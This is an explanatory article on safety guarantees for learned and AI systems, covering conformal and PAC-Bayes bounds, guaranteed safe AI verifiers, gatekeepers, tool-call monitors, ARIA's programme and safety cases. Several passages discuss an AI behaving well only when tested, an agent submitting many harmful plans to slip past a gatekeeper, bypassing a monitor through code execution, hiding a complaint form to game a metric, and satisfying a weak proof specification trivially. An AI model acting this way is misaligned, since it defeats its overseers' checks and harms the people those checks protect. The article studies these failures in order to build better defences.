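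PAC-Bayes bounds apply to policies that training has fitted to the data. Before seeing the data, the designer chooses a probability distribution over policies, called the prior. Training produces another distribution, from which the system draws its policy at random. In one standard form, with confidence 1 − δ,

true failure rate ≤ failure rate in training + √((KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

where n is the number of training runs and KL measures how far training has moved the distribution away from the prior. Suppose a policy fails in 2 per cent of 1,000 training runs, KL is 10 and δ is 0.05. The true failure rate is then at most about 11 per cent. Because the formula shows the cost of moving away from the prior, an algorithm can minimise the whole bound during training.

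| Method | What it limits | What the probability or confidence refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-free testing | failure rate of one fixed system | possible test records |
| Conformal prediction | error in the next run | calibration data and the next run together |
| Scenario approach | failure rate of the chosen design | possible sets of scenarios |
| PAC-Bayes | average failure rate of policies drawn at random | possible sets of training runs |

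### When the data change

All four methods assume that the data come from the conditions in which the system will operate, but those conditions can change. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, give the example of pedestrians and drivers who behave differently depending on traffic density, visibility and social norms. A bound calibrated on a quiet street may be too small for a busy one.

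The system can also cause the change. The pedestrian planner's guarantee assumes that the car's movements don't affect how people walk. This is roughly true when the car keeps its distance, but people may step back or freeze when it comes close. If the calibration data didn't include close encounters, the bound doesn't account for these reactions.

Changing a machine's controller can invalidate a bound calibrated from data, even when nobody is around the machine. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows this for barrier functions. The designer calibrates a bound on the error of a learned model of motion and adds it to the barrier condition as a safety margin. This margin changes the controller's commands, which take the machine into different states, where the model may be less accurate.

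In one example, a controller must keep a position x from falling below zero. According to the learned model, a command u changes x at rate u. In reality, x changes at rate −(1 + x)u, so commands move it in the opposite direction from the one the model predicts. During calibration, the controller always gives the same negative command, so x rises and every run is safe. If that command is −0.1, and each run lasts ten seconds and starts with x chosen at random between 0 and 1, then the model's error stays below 0.63 in 95 per cent of runs.

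If the designer now uses 0.63 as the margin, the barrier condition becomes u + γx ≥ 0.63. When x is near zero, the controller gives a positive command to push x up, but x falls instead. With γ = 0.5, every run becomes unsafe within about two seconds, even though the designer expected at least 95 per cent of runs to be safe. A larger margin wouldn't help, because at x = 0 the command is at least as large as the margin and the model's error is twice the command, so the error always exceeds the margin.

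A model that gets the direction wrong is an extreme case, but the same circularity arises whenever the controller depends on the error bound and the errors depend on the controller.

### Allowing for a stated shift

If the designer can put a limit on how much conditions will change, robust conformal prediction can account for the change. Suppose the probability of any event differs by at most two percentage points between calibration and use. A bound that covers 97 per cent of errors during calibration then covers at least 95 per cent in use. If every error might also grow by up to 0.2 m, the designer adds 0.2 m to the bound. But if probabilities could change by five percentage points, covering 95 per cent of errors in use would require a bound that covers 100 per cent during calibration, which only an infinite bound can guarantee.

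The designer has to assume the size of the shift, because data collected before a change can't show how large the change will be. If only the mix of situations changes, a designer who knows the new mix can reweight the calibration runs. For example, if night journeys make up 10 per cent of the calibration runs but 50 per cent of use, each night run should count five times as much, and each day run five-ninths as much. Reweighting works only if errors at night follow the same distribution as before.

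Rahaman and colleagues try to reduce the assumed shift. They choose a quantity that the car can observe, such as traffic density, and train a generative model to produce pedestrian movements for each density. During the journey, the car measures the density, generates synthetic runs for it and calibrates its bounds on them. The robust method then has to cover only the difference between the synthetic and the real movements. In a simulated crowd, this approach had fewer safety violations than the 2022 planner when conditions changed. The guarantee still depends on a limit on the generative model's error, and on whether the measured quantity captures the changes that matter. For example, a car that measures only density wouldn't detect that icy pavement had changed how people walk.

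Adaptive conformal prediction needs no assumption about the shift. It adjusts the risk level δₜ after every prediction:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + η(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target error rate, eₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded its bound (a miss) and 0 otherwise, and η controls the speed of adjustment. With δ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, each miss lowers δₜ by 0.0095, which makes the next bound larger. Each success raises δₜ by 0.0005, so 19 successes balance one miss. After 10,000 predictions, the share of misses must be within about one percentage point of 5 per cent, however the data changed.

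But the misses may all come at the worst time. Suppose δₜ is 0.05 when the car turns onto an empty road and makes 1,000 predictions without a miss. By then δₜ has risen to 0.55, so the bound covers only 45 per cent of past errors. If the car then enters a crowd, it could miss up to 58 times in a row before the bound becomes infinite. Rahaman and colleagues therefore reject adaptive methods for their planner, because an acceptable average over time doesn't ensure safety at each moment.

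### Systems that keep learning

A system that keeps learning after it goes into service changes its behaviour, and often the data it receives. The simplest safeguard is to train a new version separately and verify it before installing. For networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, verification is quick enough for a company to repeat the proofs after every update, although a new version might fail them.

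Statistical evidence is harder to renew. A new driving policy would need another 275 million miles without a death to repeat Kalra and Paddock's demonstration. Conformal bounds need new calibration runs if an update changes the situations the system encounters. Engineers also can't keep using the same calibration runs to choose between updates, because the chosen version would be fitted to those runs.

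Frequent updates also increase the chance of a misleading result. If a company tests 20 versions independently, each at 95 per cent confidence, the probability of at least one misleading test can be as high as 64 per cent. To keep that probability below 5 per cent, the company could limit the risk in each test to 0.25 per cent. Each version would then need about 550 million failure-free miles, twice as many as before.

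Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead limit how much each update can change the controller. After every update, the machine collects new calibration runs under its current controller. An analysis of how sensitive the machine's path is to the controller then limits how much the model's error can grow at the next update. In a simplified form, the next margin r′ must satisfy

r′ = q + k|r′ − r|

where r is the current margin, q is the newly calibrated error bound and k is the most that the error can grow for each unit of change in the margin. The new margin appears on both sides because it determines how much the controller changes.

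Suppose the current margin is 0.5, the calibrated error is 0.3 and k is 0.5. The designer can reduce the margin to 0.37, but not straight to 0.3, because the new controller might meet larger errors. If the next calibration gives 0.3 again, the margin can fall to 0.32. In the example with the motor wired backwards, k is at least 2, so the equation has no solution if the calibrated error is above the current margin, and the method would not approve an update. The approach needs a safe controller to start with, a valid limit on sensitivity and new data after each update. Each controller's guarantee is still a probability over starting states, for runs of a fixed length.

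Another option is to prove a range of controllers safe in advance and let the system learn only within that range. For example, the braking car at 10 m/s can learn from its passengers when to start braking, as long as it always starts at least 10 m from the obstacle, which is its stopping distance. Every update within this limit is safe without a new proof. A shield has the same advantage for more complicated policies. But the limit comes from a model that learning doesn't correct. On the wet road, the car needs more than 10 m to stop, so it could learn a braking point that its passengers find comfortable but that causes a collision.

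Aviation authorities treat learning in service as a separate problem. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing while in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train in advance and freeze before approval, but not models that continue to learn in flight. Neither document is binding, but both reflect that an approval applies to a particular version.

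Freezing a network's weights keeps proofs about it valid, but its statistical guarantees can still stop holding. If an airport repaints its centre lines in a different colour, TaxiNet's measured error rates may no longer apply there. Engineers would have to notice the change and collect new images to get a reliable estimate.

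## Could such guarantees cover general-purpose AI agents?

TaxiNet has a single task, so engineers can photograph taxiways and notice when somebody repaints the lines. A general-purpose AI agent, usually a language model that can also operate software, might do anything from booking a flight to editing a company's accounts, so nobody can collect a representative sample of what people will ask it to do.

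*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of powerful AI systems should still have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. It argues that testing is not enough. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests also can't rule out that a system recognises when it is being tested and behaves well only then.

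### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The guaranteed safe AI proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification in the model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

In Wing's notation, the proposal is again E, M ⊨ P, with the world model as E, the AI system as M and the safety specification as P. Wing and Seshia both co-wrote it. The proposal doesn't require synthesis. Developers can train the AI system however they like and don't need to understand its inner workings, as long as the verifier can check either the system or its outputs. The world model and the specification can each be a probability distribution over several candidates.

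Suppose an agent schedules electricity for a town. According to the world model, demand will be between 90 and 110 megawatts, two lines bring in whatever the local power station doesn't produce, and one of the lines may fail at any time. The specification requires that no line carry more than 60 megawatts. If the agent proposes running the power station at 40 megawatts, a single remaining line might have to carry 70, so the verifier rejects the schedule. At 50 megawatts, the worst case is exactly 60, and the schedule passes. The verifier can check a schedule without any information about how the agent produced it. But if a heatwave pushes demand to 115 megawatts, the line might have to carry 65, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

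The definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. In the corridor, those effects were the moves of one cart. For an agent that sends emails, they include what the recipients might do next.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
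|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | learned black-box simulator | judgements of a pool of people | ad hoc tests |
| 2 | learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | standardised tests |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written, for a few simple properties | randomised tests from templates |
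| 4 | models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | logic, with neural networks representing some human concepts | automated search for failures |
| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | the same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | hand-written, for comprehensive properties | a search that would eventually cover every input |
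| 7 | | everything people might want, in all contexts | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | a sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof |
| 10 | | | level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. But a strong verifier can't make up for a weak model. The calculation for the town is simple enough for level 10, but if the range for demand comes from a learned black-box simulator, the guarantee is no more reliable than the simulator.

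### Modelling biology and people

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about initial conditions to prove strong guarantees for AI systems in the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. A perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells, which scientists have to learn from observation.

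Their answer is to include the uncertainty in the model. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy proved safe for n steps in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.90 for 100 steps but only 0.37 for 1,000. To guarantee a 0.99 probability of safety over 1,000 steps, somebody would have to justify an ε of about one in 100,000 by some means other than the proof.

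The value of ε can also depend on the agent, just as the errors of a learned motion model can depend on the controller. Some plans look good only because of errors in the model, and an agent that searches thoroughly for the best plan is more likely to find such plans.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour with non-determinism, as in the model of the cart. This keeps the model readable, but in it the recipient of an email might do almost anything, including something harmful. A verifier that allows for every possibility would have to reject every email. To let the agent do anything useful, the designer has to rule out some human behaviour, and the guarantee then depends on people not behaving that way.

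Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This gives reason to expect that accurate models can exist, but not that people could understand them. The best available model might be a black-box simulator, which is only level 1. A verifier's model also has to be right about every plan the verifier approves, whereas a dangerous system needs only one plan that works.

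Their most general reply is that any approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is an advantage, as Alice's team found when it wrote down its assumptions about emergency commands. But explicit assumptions can be too weak to support a useful guarantee or too strong to be true.

### Specifying harm

Even for a robot on an epoxy floor, a faulty specification can make a valid proof useless, and harm is much harder to formalise than the properties of a floor. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The designer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can reliably extract beliefs from a neural network.

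A measurable substitute may fail once a system optimises it. For example, the number of complaints might be a fair measure of harm in ordinary use, but an agent could reduce it by hiding the complaint form.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are theoretical as well as practical. The argument draws partly on a result, from work still in progress, that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. NP-completeness alone needn't rule out useful verification, since verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete and often succeeds in practice. A missing specification is a more serious obstacle, because more computing power can't provide one.

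The practical approach is to start with requirements that people can write down. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in certain places, and DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens. The last requirement is easy to formalise if it means rejecting every sequence on a fixed list, but rejecting any sequence that could help someone make a harmful substance requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

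They also recommend specifications that a system can satisfy completely. An agent told to make accidents as rare as possible always has a reason to keep reducing the risk, perhaps at the expense of something the designer forgot to mention, whereas one told to keep the probability of an accident below a fixed limit can stop once it meets that limit. AI systems could help write these specifications by finding cases where two versions conflict, although people would still have to decide which version is right.

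### Leaving the agent unproved

The network inside a general-purpose agent has far more neurons than the controllers that closed-loop verifiers can handle. Some researchers are more optimistic about applying formal methods directly to large models. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the abstract of a keynote at the programming languages conference PLDI, describes frameworks that certify properties such as secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic conversations. According to the abstract, these frameworks give stronger guarantees than benchmarks or red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. But any certificate about conversations applies only to a stated set or distribution of them, and users can start conversations outside it.

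The main reply to the problem of size is to check the network's outputs instead of proving the network itself correct. A verified program, called a gatekeeper, lets an output take effect only if it comes with a valid proof or passes a check. A model checker played much the same role for the circuits that language models wrote. The program that checks a formal proof can be just a few hundred lines long, even if the proof was hard to find.

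Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a readable model of the world may be easier to build than a readable agent, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. They accept that only experience in each field can settle the question.

A gatekeeper has to withstand deliberate attempts to get past it. Suppose its world model wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand. If an agent submits 1,000 different harmful plans, and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 0.63. A designer could limit the number of attempts or stop the agent after the first rejection, but this would also interrupt an agent that made an honest mistake.

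The proposal therefore includes a monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a backup system that can take over. In the town, demand of 112 megawatts would show that the model's range is too narrow, and the backup could raise local production before a line fails. The designer can also verify the agent's plan one hour at a time, so that the model has less to predict. But neither measure can undo an irreversible action such as publishing a password, and the monitor may have no evidence of the mistake until the password is public.

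### Rules for tool calls

Most agents act through tool calls, which are requests to a program that, for instance, reads a file, sends an email or runs code. Temporal logic can express rules about the order of these calls. For example,

G (read_secret ⇒ G ¬send_outside)

means that once the agent has read a confidential file, it never sends anything outside the company again. A monitor needs only two states to enforce this. It starts in "clean", switches to "exposed" when the agent reads a confidential file, and from then on blocks every outgoing message. It is a very simple shield, because blocking a message is always possible and the monitor doesn't have to look ahead. The proof holds in every run, whatever language model controls the agent.

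sysdesign-wiki's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (2026), a set of notes on an interview with an Amazon Web Services researcher, describes a similar design for high-stakes uses. The designer formally specifies an envelope within which each agent may operate, often with temporal rules, and Amazon's AgentCore software enforces it.

The guarantee for the rule about confidential files assumes that every action goes through the monitor and that the monitor labels each one correctly. If the agent is allowed to run arbitrary code, it can read a confidential file and send the contents in one call, which the monitor might record only as "run code". If an employee has pasted confidential text into an ordinary file, the monitor stays in its "clean" state when the agent reads that file.

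Checking the content of messages is harder than checking their order. According to sysdesign-wiki, Amazon's automated reasoning checks, which compare a language model's output with a formal specification, are 99 per cent accurate. If that means one check in 100 is wrong, a task that needs many checks may well include a wrong one.

The rule also limits which tasks the agent can complete. If 15 per cent of its tasks involve reading a confidential file and then writing to a customer, the agent can't finish any of them, even the harmless ones. Letting a person approve such messages would restore these tasks, but the guarantee would then depend on the person's attention. Like other shields, the monitor can't ensure that the agent completes its remaining tasks.

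### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into this line of research through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led for almost three years. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to allow powerful AI to operate only through verified gatekeepers.

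In 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to use its mathematical tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he expected many of the required abilities to develop without ARIA's help. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been selected.

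Nora Ammann succeeded him in 2026, a change ARIA (2026) announced in April. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools. It also gives a political reason for changing course: timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

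The tools include a common mathematical language for models that combine software, physical motion and chance, and a database that can reject changes submitted without a proof. Other projects study how people can audit specifications and who should decide which risks are acceptable. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active research on proof certificates for temporal logic. It also lists a project on a framework for modelling, verification and synthesis, led by Radu Calinescu, who also worked on DeepDECS. Several other theory projects have closed, including one on learning-theoretic AI safety.

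For cybersecurity, ARIA called for "blue teams" to build and verify critical components and a "red team" to attack them. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per blue team and gives the next deadline as 31 October 2026. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA expects to fund only a small number of projects through this route.

Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. A firewall avoids some of the hardest objections because engineers can specify which data it should let through without modelling human behaviour. But a successful firewall would be little evidence that anyone could specify safe behaviour for a general-purpose agent. The revised plan keeps verified controllers for physical systems as a later goal, with a monitor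 and a backup, as in the Simplex architecture.

### When machines write the proofs

ARIA's new plan relies on AI greatly reducing the effort needed to produce proofs. DARPA's HACMS programme had shown that verified software such as seL4 could withstand expert attackers on real machines, including a helicopter. But the original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and Ammann notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size.

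AI systems can write proofs in Lean, a language whose small trusted core, called the kernel, checks every step. The kernel would accept a wrong step only if the kernel had a bug. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the kernel could not check that the translations were correct.

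The cost of producing unverified software is also falling, perhaps faster than the cost of proofs. Ammann gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without human help, a task estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. If people can't check code as fast as AI systems write it, automated proofs may be needed to keep up.

In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple argues that a proof requirement is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. A program could pass tests by memorising the expected answers, but a proof has to cover every input. An AI system can still exploit a weak specification. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof is easy. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items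 as the input.

Automatic translation of requirements into logic has a similar weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training a translator and a theorem prover together, and treating a translation as correct if the prover can prove it and the result helps to prove other statements. But a mistranslated statement can also be true and useful, so a person or an independent method has to compare the translation's meaning with the original.

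The task is easier when something already serves as the specification. One proposed example is translating a program from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The verifier has to show that both programs do the same thing and that the new one lacks certain kinds of vulnerability. The old program supplies most of the specification, but any mistake in its logic may carry over to the new one.

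If proofs took less work, engineers could also repeat them after every update, which was previously practical only for small systems. Easier proofs wouldn't change how slippery the road is or reveal that two handbooks gave the wrong priority to a safety gap. As Ammann points out, the more of the proof work machines do, the more trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people need to audit carefully. The programme therefore also funds tools that show auditors hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

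### Proofs and safety cases

A developer deciding whether to release an agent needs to know whether it is safe, but a proof can show this only under its assumptions. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable AI models should likewise be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

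A proof can be part of a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one kind of evidence and expert judgement as another. Its criteria for a proof are whether the reasoning is sound and whether the verified model corresponds to the system engineers built.

For the agent with access to confidential files, the proof would cover the monitor's two states. The rest of the safety case would have to show that no tool bypasses the monitor, that its labels are correct, and that the rule prevents the leaks the company cares about. If experts are 95 per cent confident in each claim, their confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85 per cent. A more detailed proof about the monitor wouldn't raise that minimum, but a better audit of the labels might.

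Zac Hatfield-Dodds favours a portfolio of methods. He supports formal verification but criticises how some people promote it. In his 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that many papers substantially over-claim. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a portfolio, but they want safety cases for the most capable systems to include quantitative guarantees, and they doubt that testing alone can provide these.

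The two forms of evidence also differ in who can check them. Evaluating a safety case takes judgement, and competent reviewers may disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient. Anyone with a small, trusted program can check a formal proof, even without trusting the developer who supplied it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, which depend on each side being able to verify the other's actions. A regulator or rival government would still need evidence that the proof is about the system the developer is running.
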